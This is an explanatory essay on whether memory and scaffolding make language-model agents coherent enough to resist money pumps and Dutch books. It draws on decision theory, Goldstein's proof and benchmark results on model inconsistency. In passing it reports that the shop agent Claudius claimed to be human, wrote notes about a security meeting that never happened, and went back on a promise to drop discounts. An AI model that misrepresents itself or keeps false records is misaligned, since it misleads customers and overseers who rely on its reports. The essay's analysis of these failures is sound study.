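# Whether memory and scaffolding push language-model agents toward being unexploitable

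## What exploitation means and why memory might matter

A large language model is a program that takes in a piece of text and predicts how it continues. People first used such models mostly to answer questions. Companies now also give them tools, budgets and jobs that last for days or weeks, and a model used this way is called an agent. A long-standing claim in decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, is that any agent with inconsistent preferences or beliefs can be exploited. A trader can offer it a series of choices, each of which it accepts, that lead to a result it considers worse than one it could have had. The question here is whether memory and long tasks push language-model agents toward consistent preferences and beliefs, and whether that would make them more dangerous.

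### The model and the software around it

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes how a language model produces text. The model receives a string of words and computes a probability for each word that might come next. After "long explanations of AI are", it might give 0.4 to "dull", 0.3 to "fascinating" and 0.3 to "irrelevant". The system then picks either the most likely word or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again. In a conversation, the software sends the whole exchange back through the model every time the user writes something. The model's context is the text available to it when it produces an answer, and the context window is the maximum length of that text.

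Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call language models stateless because a new session starts blank unless someone puts the earlier text back in. Restoring that text gives the model more to read but does not change the model itself, so any continuity depends on how someone selects, shortens or rearranges the text.

The engineers' remedy is persistent memory, which consists of records that a system writes in one session and reads in later ones. For instance, the internet company Cloudflare offers a service that extracts information from an agent's conversations and supplies it when the agent needs it, without filling the context window. Scaffolding is the broader term for the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, plans, repeated calls and helper agents.

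In *Project Vend*, for example, the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, searched the web for products, ordered stock from wholesalers, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop's full history would not have fit in the context window, so Claudius also had tools for saving notes on matters such as cash flow and reading them later.

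The notes join many separate runs of the model into one shopkeeper, and they are only as good as the model that writes them. At the end of March 2025, Claudius began claiming to be human and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Forgetting is a more ordinary failure. Andon Labs later put an agent named Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, and James Brooks of the Associated Press reported trouble with its ordering. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs thought the context window was the likely cause, because once an old order had dropped out of the window, the agent had no record of placing it.

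### Preferences and the money pump

An agent prefers A to B, as the term is used here, if it reliably picks A when it can have either. Its preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. They are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. A shop agent that is exactly indifferent between two suppliers will switch from one to the other for a one-cent discount. If it still has no preference after the discount, it wasn't exactly indifferent before, and its preferences are incomplete.

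A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the expected utility of the option:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent chooses X, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. If a case of ice cream is worth 10 to the shop in a warm week and −5 in a cold one, and the chance of a warm week is 0.7, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5. It therefore ranks above a case of crisps worth 4 in any weather.

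In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) asks whether rationality requires an agent to rank its options in this way. The requirement follows from four conditions on preferences: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires, roughly, that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles not reverse the preference between them. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be traded against ordinary gains. Gustafsson defends each condition by describing how a trader could exploit an agent that violates it, though for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.

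A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. The simplest one works on circular preferences, which can arise from a sensible-looking rule. Suppose a shop agent can buy cola from three suppliers. Supplier A delivers in one day at $50 a case, B in two days at $45, and C in three days at $40. The agent chooses the faster supplier unless the slower one saves at least $8. It therefore prefers A to B and B to C, since the slower supplier saves only $5 in both comparisons. But it prefers C to A, because C saves $10.

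The agent starts with a contract for one case from A. A broker offers to swap it for a contract with C, for a fee of $1. The agent still saves $9 after the fee, so it pays. The broker next offers B in place of C, again for $1. Even with the fee, B costs only $6 more than C and arrives a day sooner, so the agent pays again. Finally, the broker offers A in place of B for another $1, and the agent accepts for the same reason. It now holds the contract it began with and is $3 poorer, and the broker can repeat the cycle.

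An agent that knows the whole series in advance can do better. It can work out that it would accept the last swap, so taking B means ending up with A and less money, and it prefers C to that. So it accepts the first swap and then stops. Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats the standard pump and responds with a different series, the Upfront Money Pump. The broker first asks for $1 to leave the agent with A and make no more offers. If the agent refuses, the broker will offer B in exchange for A, and if it refuses again, C in exchange for A. Looking ahead, the agent sees that it would take C at the last offer. It prefers B to C, so it would take B at the offer before. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with B, and the agent prefers A minus $1 to B. So it pays for something it could have kept for free. The argument assumes decision-tree separability, which means that what is rational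 now depends only on options still reachable, not on options passed up earlier.

### Dutch books

The equivalent of a money pump for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark in the philosopher Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability."

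Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. If it bets at prices equal to its probabilities, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and only one will pay out, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. A much smaller mismatch also guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an agent with 0.51 on each side, which pays $1.02 for a guaranteed $1. An agent whose probabilities add up to less than one can also be exploited, because a bookmaker can buy both tickets from it for less than $1.

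Bruno de Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists against a set of stated probabilities if and only if they all fit a single probability distribution. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses this theorem to measure how exploitable a model's answers are, by computing the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar of total stakes. In the rain example, that profit is ten cents, because the 20-cent loss is spread over two one-dollar tickets. The calculation uses only the model's answers and the logical relations between the events, so it can be done without knowing whether it rains.

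Commercial agents also make contracts that amount to bets. Anthropic's December follow-up to *Project Vend* (2025), published under the same title, describes an employee's proposal that the shop fix a price for onions in advance. Claudius and a second agent, its manager, were ready to agree on 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would pay the shop. The manager agent cancelled the plan when another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures. That contract alone could have made or lost money. But suppose Claudius had signed it and then, in a session with no record of it, signed the reverse contract with another customer at $0.75. The shop would have lost ten cents a pound, or $40, at any January price.

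### Exploitable, exploited, changed

Discussions of money pumps often conflate three claims. The first is that an agent is exploitable in principle, which means only that a losing series of trades or bets exists. Goldstein offers a proof that every next-word predictor is exploitable in this sense. The second claim is that someone does exploit the agent, and the third is that the agent changes as a result.

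Employees talked Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes and giving goods away, including a tungsten cube. These were losses measured against the goal in its instructions, but they are not evidence of circular preferences. An agent with transitive preferences that ranked pleasing a customer above making a profit would also have given the cube away, and by its own preferences it would have lost nothing. Anthropic suspects something like this happened and attributes many of the bad deals to the training that makes the model helpful. An agent can also lose money without anyone exploiting it. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier within 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees.

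Opportunities for exploitation are easy to find. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week test in December 2025, Claude agents with $100 each bought and sold belongings for employees and closed 186 deals with one another.

An employee asked Claudius why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius praised the point and, after some more discussion, announced that it would abolish the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The lasting changes came from the developers, who had read the accounts and responded to the losses. For the second phase, they moved to newer models, showed each item's purchase price in the inventory, and instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss then largely disappeared, although employees still found ways to trick it.

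AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists what it would take for an agent to change without such help. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency, which may involve a great many preferences. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough for the agent to make the problem a priority. The agent has to respond to the prospect of loss by becoming more consistent, rather than by concluding that losing the money was fine because each trade was good. It also has to be able to alter its own preferences. Grace adds that something similar may hold for an outside party with power over the agent, such as its maker. Where conditions like these hold, there is coherence pressure, meaning any process that makes a system more coherent because incoherence has some disadvantage. A coherent agent has beliefs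 that fit a single probability distribution and a consistent rule of updating, and preferences that fit a single utility function. Money pumps and Dutch books show that an agent lacks this property. AI Impacts thinks that the pressure exists, but for all anyone knows it may often be too weak to matter.

### Where memory comes in

If the three cola trades take place in three separate sessions of a stateless model, then in each session the model gets one offer and spends one dollar to switch to a supplier it prefers to its current one. No single context shows a loss. The shop has spent three dollars, but nothing that could respond to this has had access to all three payments together. There may not even be a single agent that lost the money. Andrews notes that consistency tests apply to answers from one agent, and suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, since it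 is unclear why a weather forecaster and some other character should agree.

Goldstein distinguishes two candidates for that one agent. The agent of the model is the supposed single agent behind all the answers that one set of weights (the numbers fixed in training) gives in all contexts. The agent of the context exists within one continuing context and ends with it. A system with persistent memory doesn't fit neatly into either category. When Claudius opens its notes, a record of what earlier runs bought and paid enters the new context alongside the next offer. The balance belongs to one continuing business, and for the first time the model has the information to find the pattern. It may still miss the pattern, and how it would respond to finding it is uncertain.

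Some people worry that memory will eventually lead to more dangerous systems. Their argument has five steps, and all five must hold for the conclusion to follow.

1. Isolated answers are exploitable. The next section, on models that meet each question afresh, tests this claim.
2. Memory makes the system one continuing agent that bears its losses. The section on answers that share a context tests this within a single conversation, and the section on beliefs carried across sessions tests it over longer stretches.
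3. Something responds to those losses. There are two candidates, each with its own section: competition with rivals and trading partners, and training on long tasks.
4. The response is to unify preferences and beliefs. The section on remembering past choices asks whether an agent could escape the pumps and keep its preferences as they are. The two sections on competition and training bear on this step as well.
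5. Unified agents are more dangerous. This is the subject of the last section before the conclusion.

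## Why a model asked each question afresh gives exploitable answers

Goldstein argues that every next-word predictor, however large, is exploitable. The argument concerns related questions asked in separate sessions. The system answers each question separately, picking the answer most likely to follow it. The most likely answers to several questions may reflect different hypotheses about the world, in which case no single hypothesis fits them all.

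### How the likeliest answers come apart

Suppose A and B are two of several candidates in an election. A model asked whether A will win gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "no" 0.6, and it does the same for B. Asked whether A or B will win, it gives "yes" 0.8. These probabilities are consistent, since only one candidate can win and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. But if the model always outputs the more likely word, it will answer that A won't win, that B won't win, and that one of them will.

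Some philosophers think that people can rationally talk this way, offering their best guess on each question. Goldstein doesn't try to refute them, and rests his case on what happens when the answers are bets. He imagines a model that divides its probability among three hypotheses about the chances of A and B:

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
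| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

When asked how likely A is, the model outputs 30%, because that answer has a probability of 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each. It outputs 40% for B in the same way. For "A or B", however, hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30%. Their weights add up to 0.6, so the model outputs 30%, which is less than its 40% for B alone.

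The bets take place in an imaginary casino. The prompt gives the model $1,000 and asks at what price it would be indifferent between buying and selling a ticket that pays $100 if a certain claim is true. On the numbers above, the model will buy a ticket on A for $30, buy one on B for $40, and sell one on "A or B" for $30, so it is down $40 before the result is known. If A or B wins, the model collects $100 on that ticket and pays out $100 on the one it sold. If neither wins, no ticket pays. The model therefore loses $40 in every case. By Andrews's measure, that is about 13 cents per dollar staked, compared with 10 cents in the rain example.

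An agent unsure which hypothesis gives the true chances could avoid this loss by taking a weighted average of the chances under each hypothesis. For A, the weighted average is 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%, and the same calculation gives 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". At these prices the agent pays $46 for two tickets and receives $46 for the third, so it breaks even whatever happens. The method works for any hypotheses and weights, because a weighted average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution.

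### The same problem with preferences

Goldstein's second example replaces the hypotheses about chances with rankings of three options. The model gives these probabilities to the rankings, each listed from best to worst:

| Ranking | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | yes | no | yes |
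| C, B, A | 0.2 | no | no | yes |
| Total in favour | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Even if the model answers from a transitive ranking in each session, its most likely choices across separate sessions can be A over B, B over C and C over A. If it will also pay a small fee for each swap, a trader can move it from C to B, from B to A and from A back to C, collecting a fee each time. The same pattern appears in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox, in which every voter has a transitive ranking, yet majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

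Goldstein thinks the problem is worse when the model draws its answers at random, because it then needs only two rankings to contradict itself. If it picks A over B six times in ten, a trader could keep offering A for B until the model accepts, then keep making the reverse offer until it accepts that too, collecting a fee on each trade. The size of this problem depends on how much the answers vary. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found that repeated answers to the same question were mostly identical.

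### What the proof assumes

The argument applies to questions asked in separate sessions, since a model that can read its earlier answers could make later ones consistent with them. It also makes two assumptions about the model's word probabilities. The first, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence, is that the probabilities respect what sentences mean, so that "yes" is as likely after "Is A true?" as "no" is after "Is A not true?" An ideally rational model would meet this standard, but real models sometimes don't. Goldstein gives an example from Berglund and colleagues, who found that models trained on the statement that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space could not answer who the first woman in space was. GPT-4 made such mistakes much less often than GPT-3.

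Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that no ordinary language model can respect logic in this way. A model spreads a total probability of one over all the strings it could produce. If some of it goes to strings other than a sentence and its negation, those two get less than one between them. But the chance that a claim is true and the chance that it is false must add up to one. This objection doesn't apply to Goldstein's version of the requirement, which compares only the "yes" and "no" answers to a given question. Asher and Bhar also expect language models to accept bad bets. If a model's probabilities don't reflect the logical relations between questions, its answers will be consistent only by luck or special arrangement.

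The second assumption is that the model is uncertain enough about likelihoods and preferences. If it gave one hypothesis more than half of the probability, that hypothesis would determine its most likely answer to every question, and the answers would all be consistent with each other. Goldstein expects models to be less certain than that, because the text they learn from varies as much about likelihoods as about any other subject, and because developers penalize extreme predictions.

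This uncertainty also has to take a particular form. The betting example works because hypotheses 2 and 3 differ about A and about B but agree on "A or B". A model that answers questions on every subject gives a bettor many chances to find such a match. For preferences, a result from economics provides a counterexample to Goldstein's stronger claim that a cycle must exist somewhere once the model spreads its probability over enough rankings.

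A language model first gives each possible next word a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists use the same formula for people who choose by utility but with some random error:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of word i, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If a word stands for an option, its score can serve as the option's utility. Suppose the scores make the probabilities of A, B and C proportional to 3, 2 and 1. The model then picks A over B with probability 3/5, B over C with probability 2/3, and A over C with probability 3/4. A distribution over all six possible rankings, in which no ranking has a probability above one third, gives the same figures. So this model is semantically coherent and very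 uncertain, but its most likely choices follow the order A, B, C without any cycle.

Goldstein comes close to this point when he writes that the amount of incoherence may depend on whether the rankings largely agree. His examples prove that a next-word predictor can be exploitable even if its probabilities are perfectly coherent, but not that every such predictor is, so the exploitability of a given model has to be measured.

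### Ways out of the trap

A model could avoid the trap by treating some questions as primary and adjusting its other answers to fit. In the election example, a model that leans toward "no" for A and for B would raise the probability of "no" for "A or B" from 0.2 to at least 0.51. This sacrifices semantic coherence, and Goldstein sees two difficulties with it. The first is deciding which questions are primary. Simple claims can't always come before complex ones, because if A, B and C are the only candidates, "no" to A and "no" to B require "yes" to C, which is just as simple. The second is that the adjusted probabilities would make the model less accurate at predicting what people write, since people who accept A generally accept "A or B" too.

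The other way is for the model's earlier layers to average the three hypotheses and its last layer to put nearly all the probability on "21%". Goldstein allows that such a model is conceivable but thinks that training to predict text works against it. If so, the obstacle is what the training rewards, and a different kind of training might remove it. Yet he presents the barrier as architectural, one that no amount of extra data or computing power could overcome.

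Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes averaging easier. A model that works by next-word prediction can still list the three hypotheses, weight them and add up the results. The calculation is then in its context when it answers, so "21%" is by far the most likely continuation.

The model would still have to reason the same way in every session. Suppose it thinks only of hypotheses 1 and 2 when pricing A, only of 1 and 3 when pricing B, and only of 2 and 3 when pricing "A or B", and gives equal weight to the two it has in mind. Even careful averaging then gives 20%, 25% and 30%. The model pays $45 for the first two tickets, sells the third for $30, and loses $15 whoever wins. Reasoning can therefore shrink the loss without removing it. Andrews cites Paleka and colleagues (2025), who found substantial inconsistency even in forecasts from models using extended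 reasoning.

Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well, is a more serious challenge to the proof. The trained model still assigns probabilities to words and picks from them, so Goldstein considers this training irrelevant. But his defence of the uncertainty assumption relies on the model having learned to match the variety of human text. Rewards for accurate forecasts or profitable trades don't favour reproducing that variety, so a model can give one answer with near certainty without being penalised.

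Buchanan and Foster show that further training can put a chosen utility function into a model's scores. They fine-tuned an openly available model, adjusting its weights to give it a preset level of risk aversion, and its choices then closely matched the target. The experiment covered one kind of decision and provides little evidence about whether ordinary training would make a model consistent across subjects.

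### Coherent beliefs inside an incoherent model

Some researchers look for a model's beliefs inside the network instead of in its answers. Hofweber and colleagues infer beliefs from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". Others train a classifier to estimate how likely a sentence is to be true from the network's internal activity. These internal probabilities could be coherent even when the answers aren't.

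Goldstein replies that they don't function as beliefs, because people's beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, whereas a language model's output depends only on how probable each word is. This is less convincing as a general claim about models, since he grants that a network could in principle develop utilities in its deeper layers, and the scores that Buchanan and Foster study already behave somewhat like utilities. But the reply does show that hidden coherence doesn't protect a model from a trader. The trader deals only with the model's answers, and a model that answers as in the casino example will lose $40 whatever its internal probabilities are.

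Goldstein imagines a mind trapped inside a language model, with its own goals and no interest in casino winnings. Such a mind may lose nothing it values by placing losing bets. But if the model is handling a company's budget, the company still loses the money.

### Separate answers about probability

Models give exploitable answers in practice. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered related questions in separate chats with reasoning set to low. The last column below gives the least the model would lose if it traded one-dollar tickets at its own prices.

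| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% | 5 cents |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% | 23 cents |
| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026? | 60% | Will it control at least 75%? | 80% | 20 cents |
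| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% | 7 cents |

In the Donbas case, a bettor sells the model a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if Russia controls at least 75%, and buys one from it for 60 cents that pays $1 if Russia controls at least 70%. The model is down 20 cents and can't win it back, because whenever the ticket it bought pays, the ticket it sold pays too. If Russia controls at least 70% but less than 75%, only the ticket it sold pays, and the model owes another dollar.

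These examples don't show how often such mismatches occur, but the last pair suggests a cause. It asks one question in two wordings, and a model whose probabilities followed the meaning of sentences would have given the same answer to both. Gemini gave different answers, so it didn't meet this condition, which Goldstein's proof assumes. The proof shows that even a model that meets it may still be exploitable.

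Goldstein also contrasts models with people, whose mistakes psychologists explain through specific biases. He thinks models have no comparable biases and just follow their word probabilities. But Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that earlier models' judgments were often incoherent and departed from probability theory in systematic ways that resembled human errors. The models may well have learned these patterns from human text, in which case they have humanlike biases and are also following their word probabilities.

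Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* that both kinds of inconsistency are directly exploitable. They constructed Dutch books from models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences.

### Separate answers about preferences

Outright cycles seem to be rare when the options are simple. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. The models had to answer with a single token, such as the letter of an option, so they could not reason first. Their choices were transitive or very nearly so. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) had reported similar results for Meta's older Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with violations only in the versions tuned for chat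 or instruction following.

The strength of the preferences was less stable. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, moving an option within the list could change the value a model attached to it, as could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the first two. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent, which limits what a trader could gain from them.

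Larger mismatches appear when a model expresses the same preference in two ways. The LessWrong post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports on 25,920 calls to four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In its example, a business can pursue a lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job or one with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommends the first lead, but in a separate session it sets a higher price on the second. Suppose it prices the first at $230 and the second at $260, and will trade at those prices. A broker can sell it the second lead for $260, swap that for the first, which the model prefers, and then buy the first back for $230, leaving the business $30 poorer and with no lead.

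Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran a more systematic test of this kind. They gave six models short descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, and asked two kinds of question. One was the most the person would pay for a particular item. The other was how much the price of one of two items, both with stated prices, would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Each model answered each of the 300 questions 15 times, and no prompt contained an earlier question or answer.

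Suppose two hotel rooms both cost $150, and a model estimates that the person would pay up to $200 for the first and $260 for the second. To be consistent, it should also estimate that the person would find the rooms equally attractive if the second cost $60 more. If its estimate is $20 instead, an agent that traded on these answers would buy the second room for $260 and exchange it for the first room plus $20. It would then sell the first room for $200, leaving it with no room and $40 less than it started with.

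Ford and colleagues looked for the set of item values that came closest to explaining all of a model's average answers. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each description of a person's wishes. Five of the six models gave answers in every group that no set of values could explain, beyond what chance would account for. The sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed in four groups. For flights and apartments, the typical error that remained was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed prices, depending on the model. It was much larger for hotels. The table also shows how often the two kinds of question gave clearly different results in 48 direct comparisons, and how often they clearly favoured opposite offers:

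| Model | Remaining error, hotels | Different results | Opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.9% | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.9% | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.2% | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23.2% | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.0% | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 44.9% | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Qwen has the largest error for hotels but the fewest clear differences, probably because its answers varied more from one call to the next. A second check used only questions about pairs and compared a direct answer about two offers with the sum of the answers along a path through a third. The mismatches were generally smaller, and the share that chance could not explain ranged from 6% for Qwen to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8.

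The models were estimating another person's preferences, so the results are not evidence of the models' own preferences. A seller could still exploit those estimates when an agent shops on someone's behalf. The hotel figures come from three rooms at three prices each. People are also known to give inconsistent prices, but Ford and colleagues didn't ask them the same questions, so it is unclear whether the models do worse than the people they stand in for. More advanced models may not do better. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that such models often answer questions about beliefs rationally but become more like people on questions about preferences.

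The experiment also separates two causes of incoherence. If a model met Goldstein's assumptions and drew its answers at random, the average of many answers to each question would approach the weighted average of its hypotheses. In the casino example, the three averages would be near 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent with each other. Ford and colleagues compared averages, allowing for random variation, and still found them inconsistent. Part of the mismatch could come from the settings used to draw the answers, or from the assumption that price subtracts from an item's value. But the most likely explanation is that the models give the same room different values depending on how the question is asked, and asking the same question more often would not correct that.

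## Whether answers become coherent when they share a context

Goldstein's proof doesn't apply within a single conversation, because the model can read its earlier answers and make later ones consistent with them. Experiments can test whether models do this. It is also unclear who loses the money when one model holds several conversations at once.

### The agent of the context

If all three bets in the casino example come up in one conversation, the model has already priced A at $30 and B at $40 by the time it reaches "A or B". Goldstein suggests that a very powerful model might be certain of the rules of probability, in which case it could only continue a prompt that puts A at 30% and B at 40% with 70%. The model is still predicting the next word, but its earlier answers make one continuation far more likely than the rest. The agent of the context can therefore be coherent even if the agent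 of the model, which covers every context, is not.

Goldstein compares this to a proposal by Shanahan and colleagues, who describe a language model as a device that plays different characters in different contexts. The character depends partly on how the model happens to answer the first few questions.

It also depends on their order. Suppose a second conversation opens with "A or B". The most likely answer is 30%, because two of the three hypotheses agree on it. To stay consistent, the model then has to price one of A and B at $10 and the other at $20. Each conversation is now coherent, but the two disagree with each other, so a bettor can buy a ticket on "A or B" from the second for $30 and sell it to the first for $70. The bettor keeps $40 whatever happens, which is the same amount the model lost in the original casino, where the mismatch was within one set of answers.

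Neither conversation has produced a good estimate. The conversations have settled on 70% and 30%, but the weighted average of the three hypotheses was 46%. Coherence doesn't require accuracy, and as *Dutch Books for Language Models* notes, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

Goldstein asks what we should think of a person who behaved this way, whose betting dispositions are incoherent but who bets coherently whenever she remembers her previous bets. Perhaps her first few choices give her coherent beliefs. Or perhaps her beliefs stay incoherent, and remembering her earlier choices stops the conflicting beliefs from affecting her later bets. Someone betting against her doesn't need to know which description is right, because either way she becomes exploitable again as soon as she forgets. The case resembles resolute choice, which has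 its own section below.

An agent can also avoid the loss by considering the bets together. Rabinowicz (2014) argues in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that an agent that is good at logic and arithmetic, and would rather be better off than worse off, can be exploited only if it decides on offers separately. If the casino offered all three bets as a package, such an agent would notice the $40 loss and turn the package down. It could do so without changing its probabilities, since it might consider each bet fair but the combination bad. The value of a combination often differs from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a diner who can have only one piece of cutlery may choose the knife over the fork, but a diner who already has a knife gains more from a fork than from a second knife. Rabinowicz concludes that coherence protects agents who can't decide everything jointly, or who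 find it too much trouble.

A model that answers in separate sessions is an extreme case of an agent that decides on each offer separately. A running conversation is less extreme, because the model can see earlier offers, though not later ones. Rabinowicz allows that an agent deciding one offer at a time might escape exploitation if its earlier choices influenced its later ones in the right way. He thinks it unsafe to rely on this, because the influence could just as well work against the agent. Earlier text in a context window could likewise help or hurt a model. After accepting two bets, the model might check the third against them, or it might accept the third just because it accepted the others.

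### Whose loss it is

The argument about memory applies only if one continuing agent bears the losses, and it isn't obvious that the two conversations about A and B belong to one agent. Christensen (1991) showed in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* that a bookmaker can exploit two people jointly even when neither is irrational. Suppose one friend thinks there is a 70% chance of rain and another thinks there is a 30% chance. A bookmaker pays the second friend 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, then sells it to the first friend for 70 cents. If it rains, the first friend gains 30 cents and the second loses 70. If it stays dry, the first loses 70 cents and the second gains 30. Together they lose 40 cents either way, even though each made a bet that was fair by their own probabilities.

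Christensen was criticizing the diachronic Dutch book argument, in which a person makes some bets before a change in belief and some after. The example also applies to two sessions of a model. A sure loss across the pair doesn't show a mistake in either session.

It doesn't show how many agents there are, either. *Should we agree?* (2022) points out that a coherent person must give the same probability to logically equivalent statements. The bets that exploit someone who fails to do this have the same structure as the bets that exploit two people who disagree about one statement. Gemini's answers of 3% and 10% about the same conflict between India and Pakistan could be treated as coming from one inconsistent forecaster or from two who disagree, and a bettor would make the same seven cents either way.

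Skyrms (1993) thinks that doubts like Christensen's come from looking at pairs of belief states. He argues that coherence over time is a property of a strategy, meaning how the agent will change its beliefs in response to what it learns. This gives some support to treating the model as a single agent, because its weights are a single rule that determines its word probabilities in every context, whereas two friends have no common strategy. However, different sessions may work for different customers, and it would be odd to call the model irrational for failing to protect a joint interest that no one has.

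When two sessions of one model value a bet differently, the effect depends on whose money is at stake. Suppose the first session buys the ticket on "A or B" from the second for $50. The first values it at $70 and the second at $30, so each expects to gain $20. If both spend from the same account, the bet doesn't change the balance, because one session wins what the other loses. If they act for different customers, one customer gains at the other's expense. The two sides together lose for certain only if someone else takes a cut, as the bettor did by buying at $30 and selling at $70.

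Suppose a company's main agent hands out work to helper agents that have separate contexts but share one budget. One helper sells a ticket for $30 and another buys the same ticket for $70. The company has lost $40, even though each price looked fair to the helper that agreed to it. Unlike the two friends, the company has a reason to want its helpers to agree. But neither helper can see the loss, since each knows only one of the prices. The main agent or an accountant could find it by reading both records.

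The hardest case is an agent whose notes are deleted between two trades. It sells the ticket for $30 and then buys it back for $70, which leaves the business $40 poorer. If we identify the agent with its context, the agent that sold the ticket ended before the second trade. Goldstein observes that its successor runs on the same weights but has no access to the earlier outputs, so it might have very different preferences. If we identify the agent with the model, it still exists, but it has no account of its own, so the loss is not its own.

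This question hardly comes up with people, because someone who forgets a debt still owes it. Perrier and Bennett note that a human agent persists over time through a body and a unified mind, while a corporation depends on stable institutions such as the law. A language-model agent has nothing comparable unless someone provides it, for instance by putting the agent in charge of a business with a bank account. The business bears the losses whether or not the agent has memory.

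Memory affects how strongly the loss counts as evidence that the model is irrational. Rabinowicz requires that an exploiter know no more than the agent, since anyone can lose money to a better-informed opponent. Goldstein thinks his casino meets this condition, and the casino indeed needs no inside information about who will win the election. But Rabinowicz adds that a bookmaker has to know the agent's probabilities to design the bets, so to meet the condition the agent must know them too. A bettor who has talked to three separate sessions knows all three prices, while each session has access only to its own. The charge of irrationality is therefore weak against any single session, but much stronger once all three prices are in one context, because the bettor then no longer knows more than the model.

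### Stateless underneath

Perrier and Bennett (February 2025) doubt that memory turns a language model into a lasting agent. They describe memory as "just another form of context" that leaves the model itself unchanged. Two agents can run on one model with overlapping memories, and a single agent can switch from one memory store to another in the middle of a task. These cases make it unclear whether there are several agents or several views of one system.

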